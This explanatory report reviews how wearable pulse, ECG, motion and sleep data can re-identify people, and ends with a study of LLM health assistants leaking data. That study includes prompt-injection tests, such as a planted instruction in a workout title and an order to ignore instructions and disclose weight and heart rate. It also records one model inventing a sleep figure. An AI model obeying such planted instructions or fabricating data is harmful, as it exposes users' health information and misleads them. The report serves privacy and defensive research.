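Shao and colleagues tested PPG directly. Their 26 volunteers, with an average age of 23, wore the watch while resting, walking, talking and doing other everyday activities. The system assigned 88.1% of test windows to the right person, while guessing would get about 4% right. It correctly identified 99% of one volunteer's windows but only 68% of another's. Its false rejection rate was 11.8%, its false acceptance rate 0.48% and its equal error rate 2.8%.

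These scores depended on four channels and varied training data. Accuracy fell to about 44% with a single green channel, and to about 42% with training on resting data alone. But one channel can be enough in easier conditions. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* cites CorNET, an earlier system that identified 20 people with 96% accuracy from one channel at the wrist.

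Studies differ on how many readings a second recognition needs. Shao and colleagues lowered the sampling rate of a separate public dataset of 22 people, originally recorded at 500 readings a second. Accuracy stayed at 97–98% down to 25 readings a second and dropped by about five percentage points at 20. Tang and colleagues found that performance fell at much higher rates. On one of their wrist sensors, the equal error rate rose from 8% at 60 readings a second to 26% at 30, while results from fingertip recordings hardly worsened. A company therefore can't assume that a low sampling rate makes stored waveforms anonymous, although it may help with wrist recordings.

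Tang and colleagues' model, RAPID, takes two 6-second pulse segments and estimates whether they come from the same person. They tested it only on people it had not been trained on, which is harder than recognising people it had. On fingertip recordings from a hospital database of about 1,400 people, the equal error rate was 7%. The group is large for this field, but the test used sampled pairs, half of them from the same person. Picking one person out of 1,400 would be much harder.

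RAPID, tested on the wrists of 28 volunteers, had an equal error rate of 6% or 9% for still recordings, depending on the sensor, and 26% or 29% once the data included activities such as walking and jumping. Adding a quality filter lowered the rate for one sensor to 3.5%, the study's headline result, but only about a quarter of the samples passed the filter. Discarding the rest is inconvenient for someone waiting for a watch to unlock, but a company with months of stored waveforms could easily do so and use only the stillest hours of the night.

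### Why a single session flatters the result

The way researchers divide their data can make a test too easy. Shao and colleagues used 60% of each person's windows for training and 20% for the final test, and they don't describe separating the sets in time. If the division was random, about 84% of the test windows shared two seconds of signal with a training window, because each window overlaps two neighbours and the chance that both fell outside the training set is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A model can do well on such windows partly because it was trained on some of the same signal.

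Windows from the same session, even when they don't overlap, share the same strap position, much the same skin temperature and the same mood, which can make the wearer easier to identify. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) raises the same concern about ECGs, where same-session scores may partly reflect posture and electrode placement. Using a temporal split, with training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones, removes most of this advantage.

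Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality in Visual Representation of Pulse*, recorded the fingertip pulses of 20 people at rest on three consecutive days, in 3-minute segments. They first mixed the three days across the training and test sets, then trained on two days and tested on the third. In a separate cross-day study, Tang and colleagues recorded 32 seated people on five consecutive days. Alecci, Laporte and colleagues (2025), in *What the Heart Can(not) Tell*, used about 700 hours of wrist recordings from 42 students, taken during lectures across a 13-week term.

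| Study | People | Same session, or days mixed | Different day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues, fingertip | 20 | 90% correct; equal error rate 2.9% | 56% correct; equal error rate 14.4% |
| Tang and colleagues, wrist, sitting | 28 for the same session, 32 across days | Equal error rate 6% | Equal error rate 26% after one day, 31% after four |
| Alecci and colleagues, wrist, in lectures | 42 | 59% correct | 19% correct in the second half of the term |

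Sun and colleagues offer the best-controlled comparison, because the people, the sensor and the model stayed the same. Their 56% accuracy is still far above the 5% expected from guessing, so some of what distinguishes one person's pulse from another's lasts overnight. However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because participants wore a finger clip and rested for five minutes before each recording.

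In the cross-day results from Tang and colleagues, most of the loss in accuracy appears within a day. The best equal error rate on the third day was 33%, slightly worse than on the fourth, so the later differences may be noise. The paper gives 5.3% for the second day, which is almost certainly a misprint, because a rate that low would require an AUROC of at least 0.90 and the paper reports 0.81 for the same test.

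An older study, *Biometric Authentication Using the PPG* (Sancho, Alesanco and García, 2018), found a similar range when it tested long-term recognition on four databases. *Transcending Conventional Biometry Frontiers* reports that the study's equal error rates ran from 6.9% to 20.8%, depending on the time between recordings.

### From the laboratory to the lecture hall

To measure how much of the published success came from easy tests, Alecci and colleagues rebuilt two published methods, from 2020 and 2023, and added their own, which feeds 160 hand-chosen features into XGBoost. On the original laboratory data, the 2020 method identified 94% of 40-second windows correctly among 53 people. On data from a single day of lectures, with the same amount of data per person, it identified 46% correctly. The accuracy of the team's own method fell from 89% to 59%.

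Next they trained both methods on data from the first half of the term and tested them on data from the second. With the amount of training data held constant, the accuracy of both methods dropped to 10%. With all the available data, the 2020 method reached 16% and their own reached 19%. Guessing among 42 students would be right about 2% of the time, so these scores are low but better than chance.

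The 2023 method, which judges whether two 6-second segments come from the same person, did even worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on its original data, 0.09 on one day of lectures and 0.02 across the term. It judged 70% of the pairs from the lecture day correctly, but that figure is high only because most of the pairs came from different people.

These figures may well understate how accurately a pulse signal can identify its wearer. All the students wore one model of wristband, the Empatica E4, whereas the laboratory data came from other sensors, so some of the fall may be due to the hardware. Tang and colleagues' results support this. On recordings from 15 people keeping still while wearing an E4, RAPID's equal error rate was 23%, compared with 6% and 9% on the team's own two wrist sensors. The students were also close in age, which probably makes their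 pulses more alike than those of a random group. Neither published method uses anything like the foundation models that researchers now train on data from hundreds of thousands of people.

The students also got a different wristband for each lecture, so that the models couldn't learn to recognise a particular device. This was a sensible precaution for a study of pulses. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained on one watch worked poorly on another of the same make and model, probably because of small differences in the sensor and how it sat on the skin. But real users tend to wear the same watch for years, so someone trying to match their records could use the quirks of the watch as well as those of the pulse. That advantage would disappear when the user bought a new watch.

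### Strangers and large groups

Alecci and colleagues trained a model on 15 students and then added up to 27 others to the test. Performance fell steadily because the model could only match each person to one of the original 15. An open-set test includes people outside the training group in this way and measures whether the system rejects them.

Shao and colleagues ran a live test with 20 people. Each wore a watch for about 55 minutes while it collected data, and a laptop then spent 49 minutes training a model. Next, two people whose data the model had never seen wore the watch for two and a half minutes each, before and after which the user wore it. The system labelled a window of data "unknown" if the model's confidence was below 80%, then took a majority vote over five successive decisions. Apart from a warm-up period, it rejected every stranger. That is encouraging for a watch lock, but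 with only 40 short sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% per session. The test also took place soon after enrolment, when recognition is easiest.

Group size also strongly affects identification. In the classroom data, identification was almost perfect with two students, worsened quickly as the group grew to 18, and levelled off at around 35. We can't predict from a plateau between 35 and 42 people how well identification would work among 100,000.

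The 0.48% false acceptance rate from the 26-person study also seems to depend heavily on the size of the group. About 11.9% of the classifier's answers were wrong, and each wrong answer was a false acceptance for only one of the 25 other people, so the rate was 11.9% divided by 25, or 0.48%. In a smaller group, the same share of wrong answers would have produced a higher rate.

Suppose, all the same, that the rate held for strangers. Someone compares one unnamed signal with the stored signals of 100,000 people:

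- 100,000 × 0.0048 = 480 false matches.
- If the wearer is among the 100,000, there is an 88% chance that the list includes them too.

No one could name the wearer from such a list, but it is about 200 times shorter than the original. Knowing the wearer's sex and approximate age would shorten it further, but the benefit would be limited because people with similar pulse waves are probably similar in age and sex. At the error rate Tang and colleagues found after one day, the same search would return about 26,000 false matches and miss the wearer one time in four.

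### Do more windows solve the problem?

A stored record contains thousands of windows, and combining them could greatly reduce the errors. If the system accepted a match only when at least two out of three windows agreed, and errors were independent, the false acceptance rate would fall from 0.48% to about 0.007%, leaving seven false matches among the 100,000 people. The false rejection rate would fall from 11.8% to 3.8%. Requiring three out of five windows to agree would reduce the expected number of false matches to about 0.1.

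But windows from one person are not independent evidence. Overlapping windows share some of the same heartbeats. More importantly, if a stranger's arteries produce a wave like the wearer's in one window, they will produce it in the next as well. In the extreme case, the 480 false matches are 480 people who always resemble the wearer, and adding more votes will not remove them. False rejections also cluster, because a fever or a loose strap can spoil a whole day's windows. The real benefit of voting lies between this case and full independence, and it should be greater when the windows come from different days and activities.

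The 19% score applies to single 40-second windows, so it doesn't show how often a vote over many windows would identify the right student. If the model names a student correctly in 19% of their windows and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the 41 others, at about 2% each, a vote over a few hundred windows would nearly always pick the right student. But if it names one classmate in 30% of the windows, the vote would pick that classmate instead. The 19% could also be an average across a few students whom the model recognises often and others whom it hardly ever recognises. A low score per window is therefore weak reassurance for someone whose waveforms a company has kept for months.

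### Larger models and larger groups in 2026

*Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) tests ECG recognition on tens of thousands of people, far more than any of the PPG studies above, including the one that used the hospital database. It also includes open-set searches, in which the person may not be enrolled in the system.

Foundation models could close some of this gap, because they are often trained much like models built to recognize people. Google's model was trained to place embeddings from the same person close together, and *BCG-FM* (2026) describes an Apple model trained on pairs of recordings from the same participant, using data from about 141,000 watch users. Embeddings from such models can be grouped by person, as *HiPPT* (2026) found for a PPG model it used as a baseline.

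Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how well such embeddings identify people in *Teaching PPG How, Not Who*. Using recordings made during surgery, they trained a small network on top of existing PPG models to predict the embeddings that an ECG model produces from ECG recorded at the same time. The embeddings from their best version identified the right person among 75 about 23% of the time, compared with 1.3% for guessing. None of these 75 people's recordings were used to train the network.

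This is a real signal, but it falls well short of reliable identification. The test did not compare recordings from different days, so it doesn't show that a person can be recognized over time. Wu and colleagues define a person's identity as the average embedding of one monitoring session, which would also reflect how the sensor sat that day. Their main aim was to make models learn less about who a patient is and more about how the patient's condition changes. The version they recommend for that purpose found the right person only 12% to 16% of the time.

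### Raw waveforms against heart-rate figures

Plain heart-rate figures don't record the shape of the pulse wave, so they are much less distinctive. In the invented figures from the discussion of resting heart rate, the standard deviation is 10 beats a minute between people and 2 between one person's nights. A single night's figure can then separate people into only about five levels (10 divided by 2). Sleep times, activity and the way the heart rate rises and falls would distinguish people further.

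*Biometric-Based Wearable User Authentication During Sedentary and Non-sedentary Periods* (2018) divided minute-by-minute Fitbit records from 421 users into 5-minute windows. The records included heart rate, steps, calories burned and MET, a related measure of exertion. A short paper titled *Summary* (2019), which used the same kinds of data from over 400 Fitbit users, reports an average accuracy of about 93% at verifying users who were sedentary and 90% for those who were active. Calories and MET worked best, and step counts made little difference.

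The strong results from calorie data are suspect because Fitbit estimates calories partly from the height, weight, age and sex that a user has entered, which gives each person a nearly constant figure while sitting still. A system that recognises this figure is identifying the user more by their profile than by their heart. This may not matter for privacy, since apps share calorie figures along with the other data. But the 93% score reflects more than heart rate, and verifying a claimed identity is easier than searching for an unknown one. If the false acceptance rate were 7%, a search of 100,000 people would produce about 7,000 false matches.

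For raw waveforms, recognition within one session is well established in groups of a few dozen. After a few days, a pulse still carries some information about whose it is, but errors are too frequent for a single window to be enough to pick one person out of a large database. Over months, the main evidence comes from one group of students wearing one model of wristband. Alecci and colleagues also list a seven-month test on 28 people, which combined PPG with skin conductance and movement and reached 66% accuracy at matching recordings. This evidence is too limited to show that long-term recognition works, or to rule out better results from a newer recognition model with months of data per person.

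The evidence doesn't establish that anyone can recognise a wearer months later from heart-rate figures without the waveform. A more practical danger is that someone matches two records of the same hours, which doesn't require the wearer's pulse to stay the same over time. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) compared waveforms recorded at the same moment to check whether two devices were on the same body, and achieved 95.5% balanced accuracy among 33 people.

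## Can a dataset without names be matched back to people?

Removing names from a health dataset doesn't prevent linkage, which means matching a record to another record of the same person held elsewhere. If the other record includes a name, the match reveals whose health data it is. Linkage should be easiest when both records cover the same hours, and in theory a week or two of bedtimes could be enough to pick one person out of 100,000. Matching recordings from different days is much harder. In a test on 10,770 people, software identified the right person from a recording of their walking on a later day only about 5% of the time.

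### What an attacker needs

Researchers call anyone who tries to match a record to a person an attacker, even a curious employer. The attacker starts with a reference record, which is data they know belongs to a named person. Without one, they can't link even a unique pulse to a name. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for singling out a record when nothing yet ties it to a name. Most studies of pulse recognition single out records in this way but don't go on to name the people.

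The person in the reference record must also be in the dataset, and their two records must have something in common to compare, such as the same hours, kind of signal or personal details.

Finally, the attacker needs a way to reject false matches. Software that ranks records by similarity always puts one at the top, even if the person never took part. In *WristPrint*, Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021) built a model that can also detect when a person isn't in the dataset. Their 353 volunteers, all in full-time jobs, wore a wrist motion sensor every day for ten weeks. Given 60 minutes of someone's data, the model found the right record for 94% of people who were in the dataset and wrongly matched at most 1.75% of people who weren't.

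Even these rates can produce mostly wrong names. Suppose an insurer searches such a dataset for each of its 10,000 customers, of whom 20 took part:

- Of the 20 who took part, it finds about 19.
- Of the 9,980 who didn't, it wrongly matches about 175.

Only about one in ten of the matches is right. A far larger share would be right if the insurer searched only for customers it knew had taken part in the study, perhaps because they had mentioned it online.

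*WristPrint* reports a higher headline figure, a re-identification risk of 96%. Saleheen and colleagues define this risk as a weighted average of two success rates, one for finding people who are in the dataset and one for rejecting people who aren't, so 96% isn't the share of people the model identified correctly. The figure is easy to misread that way when cited as it is in *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026), as the accuracy with which one day of motion data re-identified individuals.

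### Where named records come from

An employer or insurer that rewards exercise may already hold participants' activity data under their names. *Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) lists other sources of named data. People publish workouts through fitness apps, sometimes by accident, and cloud accounts leak. A thief can read data off a stolen watch, malware can copy it, and someone nearby may be able to intercept the watch's Bluetooth link to the phone. An insider at the company that removed the names could also have a named sample.

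Some research datasets contain data that also exists elsewhere under the participant's name. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* reports that All of Us, a large US health research programme, gives some participants a Fitbit, while others share data from one they already own. *Association of step counts over time with the risk of chronic disease* explains that the programme copies the whole history of an owner's account, including years before the programme began. The original stays in the account under the owner's name, and any app or AI assistant connected to it may hold another copy. Anyone who obtained one of these copies would have a record of the same days to compare with the research data.

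Software can also recover a pulse from video, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face. Alam (2021) argues that a camera in a public place could estimate heart rate, breathing rate and hand gestures, and reports that these measurements, when taken from wearables, together re-identified people up to 71% of the time. The result doesn't show that a camera could measure them well enough to do the same.

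### Matching copies of the same moment

The best evidence for matching video to a wearable comes from *PPG as a Bridge*, which describes a security system that unlocks a ring or an earphone after checking that its wearer is also the person looking at the phone. The system extracts a pulse from the phone's video of the face and compares 6 seconds of it with the same 6 seconds from the wearable, using 21 measures of agreement. A classifier then uses these measures to decide whether both signals came from the same person.

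Among 33 people sitting down, the system had a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, which is the average of the share of true pairs it accepted and the share of false pairs it rejected. The figure fell to 70.4% when the researchers compared recordings of the same person made 60 seconds apart, so the system relies mostly on the timing of particular heartbeats. When three of the participants came back after three months, it worked as well as before.

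A single 6-second window would be far too weak to pick one person out of a large dataset. The equal error rate was about 5%, so a search of 100,000 people would return about 5,000 false matches. Extra windows should help more here than they do when recognising a pulse by its shape, because a stranger's heartbeats might line up for six seconds by chance but will soon drift out of step. A few minutes of good video might be enough, though the researchers didn't test such a search.

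An attacker would also face practical obstacles. The method needs the raw waveform, which wearable companies rarely share. It also needs closely aligned clocks, which the researchers achieved by dropping all the devices together in a box and lining up the jolts. Video compression can also degrade the pulse signal. The researchers switched to an iPhone because the Android phones they tried compressed the video too heavily, and clips posted online would probably cause similar problems.

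### "Slice it up"

Lange and colleagues tested a method that needs no training data. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one series in time until its rises and falls line up with another's as closely as possible. The remaining differences add up to a distance, which is smaller for closer matches. In their most successful version, the software cuts each person's record into overlapping slices as long as the attacker's sample. For each person, it compares the sample with every slice, keeps the smallest distance for each sensor and averages these distances. It then picks the person with the lowest average as the suspected source of the sample.

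The real data came from WESAD, the laboratory stress dataset, in which 15 people wore a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and motion for about 36 minutes. The slicing attack picked the right person every time from a 16-second sample. To test larger groups, the team used a generative model trained on those 15 people's data to create up to 10,000 synthetic people. With samples of about nine minutes, the attack again succeeded every time, and one search took about two minutes on a single processor core.

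These perfect scores are weak evidence that someone could be re-identified from a separate recording, because the team cut the attack samples out of the target data. They took each sample from the middle of a person's record, discarded about 16 seconds on either side and searched for the sample's owner in what was left. The sample and the remaining data closest to it came from the same session, less than a minute apart, with the strap in the same position and little time for skin temperature to change.

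The attack apparently did not depend on the shape of the pulse, because before matching, the team reduced 64 readings a second to about one every 16 seconds, which removes the individual heartbeats. The shortest successful sample was therefore a single value from each signal. The slicing attack worked with most combinations of sensors, but less well with the pulse alone.

Lange and colleagues also tested whether the attack could reject people who weren't in the dataset. On the real data, it did best when it accepted only matches with a distance of zero. That would normally mean the data were identical, which is surprising for data from two different moments. Rounding could explain it, but so could leftover overlap that made the test easier than intended.

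The 15 people whom the attack looked for in the 10,000-person test were also synthetic, so the attack was never tried on a real person in a crowd of that size. Lange and colleagues consider the test conservative because the synthetic people resemble one another more closely than the real ones do. But a model trained on half an hour of data from each of 15 people can't reproduce how thousands of real people differ, or how one person changes from day to day.

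### Does adding noise help?

Lange and colleagues then added random noise to the WESAD records but not to the attacker's samples. They had scaled each signal to run from 0 to 1, so a noise scale of 1 equals the signal's full range. At that scale, the slicing attack identified the right person 21% of the time, or 42% if the attacker knew which sensors to use. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

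Adding noise to the data made a stress detector less accurate. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 without noise, 0.87 at a noise scale of 0.5 and 0.71 at a scale of 2. At a scale of 15, stress detection was useless, but the best attack still found the right person 12% to 16% of the time.

A drop from 0.88 to 0.71 may be acceptable for telling a speech from a rest period, but it would probably be much worse for an assistant that has to report last night's heart rate. The attack also didn't include a step to remove the noise, which an attacker with a long record could partly average away. If the reference record were a leaked copy of the noisy data, it would contain the same noise and be easier to match. The experiment shows that noise disrupts this particular attack, but it doesn't provide a formal privacy guarantee.

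### Matching the same body on another day

If the two records cover different days, the attacker has to match them on a lasting physical trait. The electrocardiogram (ECG) is a natural candidate, since Apple Watch users can export the waveform. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) combined five public datasets. It gives the total as 109 people, although the datasets it lists add up to 106. Its model matched 8-second stretches of ECG to people in its training data, and labeled a stretch "unknown" when its confidence was too low.

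The model's accuracy was 85%. At the best confidence threshold, it wrongly matched 15.6% of people who weren't in the dataset to someone who was, and failed to match 12.8% of the people who were in it. Accuracy was lower, at 74%, in the scenario that Wang and colleagues consider realistic, in which the attacker doesn't know who is in the dataset.

Even the 74% probably overstates how well the attack works. Wang and colleagues built the attacker's collection by sampling from the same public datasets they attacked, so the known people's reference samples and test samples shared a source. They don't describe separating the two by date. The five datasets also differ in equipment and in the patients' illnesses, so a model could narrow the search, in one case to seven people, just by recognising which dataset a stretch of ECG came from. The study doesn't test whether an ECG from someone's watch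 would match a hospital recording made years earlier.

The evidence is much better for walking, which watches record through their motion sensors. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, used data from a US national health survey whose participants wore a wrist sensor for a week of ordinary life. Software found the stretches of walking and, for each second, counted how often each pair of acceleration levels occurred a fraction of a second apart, which captures the rhythm and force of a person's steps. For each person, the researchers trained a model on 135 seconds of walking and tested it on another 45 seconds.

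They ran the test with seconds drawn at random from the whole week, and again with test seconds from a later day than the training seconds. The table gives the best score in each case, and these scores sometimes came from different versions of the model.

| Test | People | Exact match | Right person in the top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random seconds | 13,367 | 41% | 96% |
| Later day | 10,770 | 5.2% | 32% |

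The 96% in the paper's abstract is how often the right person was in the top 1% of 13,367 people, a list of about 134. In the later-day test, which is closer to a real attack, the model usually failed to put the right person even on a list of 108. Its exact match rate of 5.2% was still about 560 times better than guessing. A motion record from another day can therefore shorten a list of suspects considerably, though it rarely identifies the person.

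Smaller groups and longer recordings make the attack stronger. With 100 people, a basic version of the model identified the right person from a later day's data 28% of the time. For people with at least 30 minutes of detected walking, the figure was 59%. People are therefore easier to identify in a small company's wellness programme than in a national survey, and a year of wearable data contains far more than 30 minutes of walking.

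Some researchers already treat raw motion data as identifying. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* cites the risk of re-identification as the reason people must apply for access to its wrist recordings, while part of its data is openly available. Nebeker and colleagues want funders to consider such controls more widely, along with enforceable agreements that forbid attempts to re-identify participants. AI health assistants usually receive step counts and workouts, which don't include the detailed movement within each step.

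### Matching by traits

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a few personal details can help in matching activity data to people. The researchers used earlier rounds of the same survey, from 2003 to 2006, when participants wore a motion sensor on the hip. They imagined a health network that sends an employer medical records without names. The employer already has its workers' names, personal details and activity data from a wellness programme, and tries to match these to the medical records.

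The team added up each person's activity in 20-minute blocks. It trained models on Monday to Wednesday and tested them on Thursday and Friday. The best model matched about 95% of 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 data, and its success depended heavily on the details it was given:

| What the attacker has | Adults matched correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Activity only | 6% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32% |
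| Six personal details, no activity | 81% |
| Six personal details and activity | 95% |

The six details were age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. Most adults in a group of this size had a combination that nobody else shared. Activity was a weak identifier on its own, but it resolved nearly three-quarters of the cases that the six details could not. Making the activity data less precise gave little protection, because it was only needed to distinguish between people with the same details. With a single total for each day, the model still matched 87%.

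The test made matching easier than it would be in a real attack. Both sides of the match used the same survey answers, so the details agreed perfectly, but an employer's file might list a different income or level of education. Among millions of people, many more would share all six details. Wearable data alone can't supply most of them. The models described earlier can infer sex and approximate age, which is closer to the 32% row, and even that row uses exact age.

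All of Us tries to limit this kind of matching. According to *Comparative analysis of fatigue and mental health*, the programme groups income into broader categories, removes detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity, and withholds any location more precise than the first three digits of a postcode. Researchers must also sign a code of conduct that bans re-identification. These measures don't disguise the sleep or activity record itself.

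### How many bedtimes identify a person?

A simple calculation shows why matching copies of the same nights could work without a waveform or any personal details. Suppose that everyone in a dataset of 100,000 people falls asleep within the same three-hour period, which contains 18 ten-minute slots. Each slot is equally likely, and each night is independent of the others. An attacker knows when one woman fell asleep on some particular nights, perhaps from screenshots of her sleep app. The expected number of strangers who match her on all of *k* nights is

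100,000 / 18<sup>*k*</sup>.

After three nights, about 17 strangers still match. After four, about one does, and after five, the expected number is 0.05.

Real sleepers are more regular than this, which makes each night less informative. Suppose instead that each person always falls asleep within their own habitual half-hour, and that these half-hours are spread evenly over the three hours. One person in six shares the woman's half-hour, and each of them has a one-in-three chance of matching her each night. After five nights, about 69 strangers would still match. After 11, the expected number falls below 0.1. A regular sleeper is harder to single out from a few nights, but an app that stores months of sleep data holds far more than 11 nights.

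A ring and a watch may disagree by ten minutes about when a user fell asleep, so an attacker can also accept the neighbouring time slots. The chance of a false match each night is then about one in six.

Shifting the dates in a dataset also makes matching harder. All of Us moves the dates in its Fitbit data by a random number of days between 1 and 365. It presumably uses one number for each person, because otherwise researchers couldn't follow anyone over time. An attacker then has to try 365 possible shifts for every record, which gives 365 times as many chances of a false match.

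| Assumption | Chance matches after 5 nights | Nights needed for fewer than 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread bedtimes | 0.05 | 5 |
| Devices may differ by one slot | 13 | 8 |
| Regular sleepers | 69 | 11 |
| Evenly spread bedtimes, shifted dates | 19 | 7 |
| Regular sleepers, shifted dates | 25,000 | 17 |

The shifted rows assume that the known nights are consecutive and count every combination of a person and a shift. Shifting the dates means the attacker needs two to six more nights, because the clock times and the order of the nights stay the same. The protection is weaker still if someone stays up late on Fridays and Saturdays, because the attacker can rule out shifts that put those late nights on the wrong days, which leaves only about 52 to try. Shifting the clock times as well would protect people better, but it would spoil the data for research on when people sleep.

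A match can be wrong even when chance matches are rare, because the woman may not be in the dataset. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that she is, and the attacker finds exactly one match after five nights in the evenly spread case. That match is about five times as likely to be a stranger as to be her. If the attacker had seven nights and still found exactly one match, it would be her about 98% of the time.

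## What changes when a language model can read the record?

The attacks described so far could identify a wearer only with a second record of that person or a fact from outside the recording. An AI health assistant already has the wearer's account details, sensor data and conversations in one place, so the risk depends on where that information goes. When researchers gave nine language models full wearable records, the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often disclosed figures that their assigned task didn't require. The three commercial frontier models almost never did. But all nine received far more data than they needed, which creates a risk even if their answers disclose none of it.

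### Over-exposure without leakage

Over-exposure happens when a model receives more personal data than it needs, even if nothing leaks in its output. Suppose a woman asks how long she slept last night. The assistant's software sends the model six weeks of sleep, heart rate, workout and body weight data, and the model replies "six hours and ten minutes". The reply leaks nothing, but the model needed only last night's sleep data.

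The company that runs the model now has a copy of the extra data, and the woman can't control what happens to it there, even if the model's answer is discreet. The data also stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. If she next asks for a note to her manager explaining why she'll be late, the model still has access to her weight and heart rate when it writes the note. Kodathala and colleagues cite CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark of workplace agents in which inappropriate disclosures rose with the number of entries in the context.

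Over-exposure is also easier to control than leakage. A system's designer decides what data the model receives before it runs, and can measure the amount. Leakage depends on the model, the wording of the request and how hard someone tries to extract the data. Security engineers treat an interface that returns more fields than its user needs as a flaw, whether or not anyone exploits it.

### Nine models and ten synthetic people

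To compare designs, Kodathala and colleagues generated 45 days of data for each of ten synthetic people, so that they knew the right answer to every question. Most of the records contained a complication found in real exports, such as five missing days, or a phone and a watch that counted the same steps. Each of the nine models answered ten questions per person, such as how long the person slept on average over the past week, under three designs: the full export in the context, open tools, and the team's own broker, a program between the model and the data.

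A separate set of 300 runs per design tested for leaks.

| Design | Health data delivered per question (median characters) | Correct answers | Runs with a leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full export | 11,630 | 83% | 55.0% |
| Open tools | 666 | 82% | 23.7% |
| Broker | 934 | 97% | 0.3% |

The full export delivered about 12.5 times as much data as the broker. That ratio depends on the length of the export, since a year of data at the same density would come to about 94,000 characters per question, while answering a question about last week would take no more data than before. Open tools delivered slightly less than the broker because the models usually fetched one measurement for a short period, though they could have fetched everything.

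For the leak tests, each record also contained one body-weight reading that none of the assigned roles called for. The team gave the model a role and a request, then searched its final text for figures that role did not call for.

| Role and request | Full export | Open tools | Broker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A scheduling assistant writes to the user's manager, using sleep data to explain a delay | 41% | 35% | 1% |
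| A running coach's assistant summarises training, and one workout title contains a planted instruction | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| A scheduling assistant receives an order to ignore its instructions and give out weight and heart rate | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| A sleep coach receives a question about weight and resting heart rate before a doctor's visit | 81% | 52% | 0% |

This is a broad definition of a leak. In the doctor's-visit scenario, users ask about their own data, and many would be annoyed if the assistant refused. In the manager scenario, the user has asked the assistant to draw on their sleep data, though perhaps not to quote the hours. These scenarios account for 92 of the 165 leaks with the full export and 65 of the 71 with open tools. Without them, the leak rate is 49% with the full export and 4% with open tools. The evidence against full exports therefore remains strong, but the case against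 open tools depends heavily on what counts as a leak.

Leak rates also differed greatly by model. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any design. Nearly all the leaks came from the six open-weight models, which leaked in 68% of runs with the full export and 29% with open tools. gpt-oss-120b leaked most often, in 37 of 40 runs with the full export, although it answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B leaked in 30 of 40 runs with the full export and in none with open tools.

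The pooled figure of 55% therefore greatly overstates the risk for someone using a leading commercial assistant, at least in these scenarios. But 20 runs can't rule out a modest leak rate. A model that leaks in 5% of runs would have about a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a leak.

### How the broker limits what the model receives

The broker, also called AskWearables, starts with a planner. The planner is a second language model that receives the question, the date, the time zone, a list of 15 measurements and eight permitted operations, but none of the stored data. It turns the question into a typed query, which works like a form with fixed fields. For "How many steps did I take in total over the last 7 days?", the planner fills in the measurement (steps), the operation (total) and the first and last dates. Software rejects any query that doesn't fit the form.

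A gate then checks the query against a grant, which is the user's permission for one agent to use certain data for one purpose. The gate is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, so nobody can talk it into an exception. The grant lists the permitted measurements, the longest period the agent may ask about and the greatest level of detail it may receive. There are four levels:

- **Level 0:** a yes or no, such as whether she slept under six hours on any night this week.
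- **Level 1:** a comparison with her own normal range, such as "moderately below usual".
- **Level 2:** actual values, such as 5 hours 40 minutes.
- **Level 3:** raw samples and full workout details, including titles and notes.

The gate picks the lowest level that can answer that type of query. If the grant allows only a lower level, the gate releases a vaguer answer instead of refusing. A scheduling assistant that requests last night's sleep data might therefore receive only the information that sleep was below usual. Tested code calculates the result, and the agent receives a short packet that includes warnings about problems such as missing days.

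The gate writes a receipt for every release or refusal, recording the agent, purpose, query and reasons for the decision. Each receipt includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old receipt breaks the chain. This can expose tampering by an outsider but not by the broker's operator, because the operator's own platform stores the fingerprints.

### How much does the 0.3% prove?

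In all four leak scenarios, the grant or the level of detail withheld every figure that the test looked for, so the broker could leak a stored figure only if its gate malfunctioned. In the only recorded leak, gpt-oss-20b made up a figure, telling the manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours" when it had received no sleep figure. The 0.3% leak rate is good evidence that the gate enforces its rules, but it doesn't show how well the broker would protect real users, who might grant far more access than the researchers did.

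All three researchers work at Sports Vision AI, the company that built the broker, and they wrote the questions, the grants and the scoring rules. They froze these before the main runs and published their code and run records, which makes the work easier to check. About a third of the leaks their first detector reported were false. They corrected the detector but didn't test the new version on a fresh labelled sample, so the leak rates for the other two designs contain an unknown amount of error.

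The broker's accuracy advantage over the full export also shrinks, from 14 percentage points to 7, when two kinds of cases are excluded. In some, the model ran out of space while working through the long record. The others came from a question about trends that used much the same rule as the broker itself.

On an outside benchmark called PHIA, the broker answered 50% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 56% for the full export. With the broker, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 65% to 45% and Claude Fable 5.2's from 67% to 52%. The largest single cause was the data minimisation. When a question asked how many days met some condition, the gate released only a yes or no, because it chose the level of detail based on the type of query, not the question.

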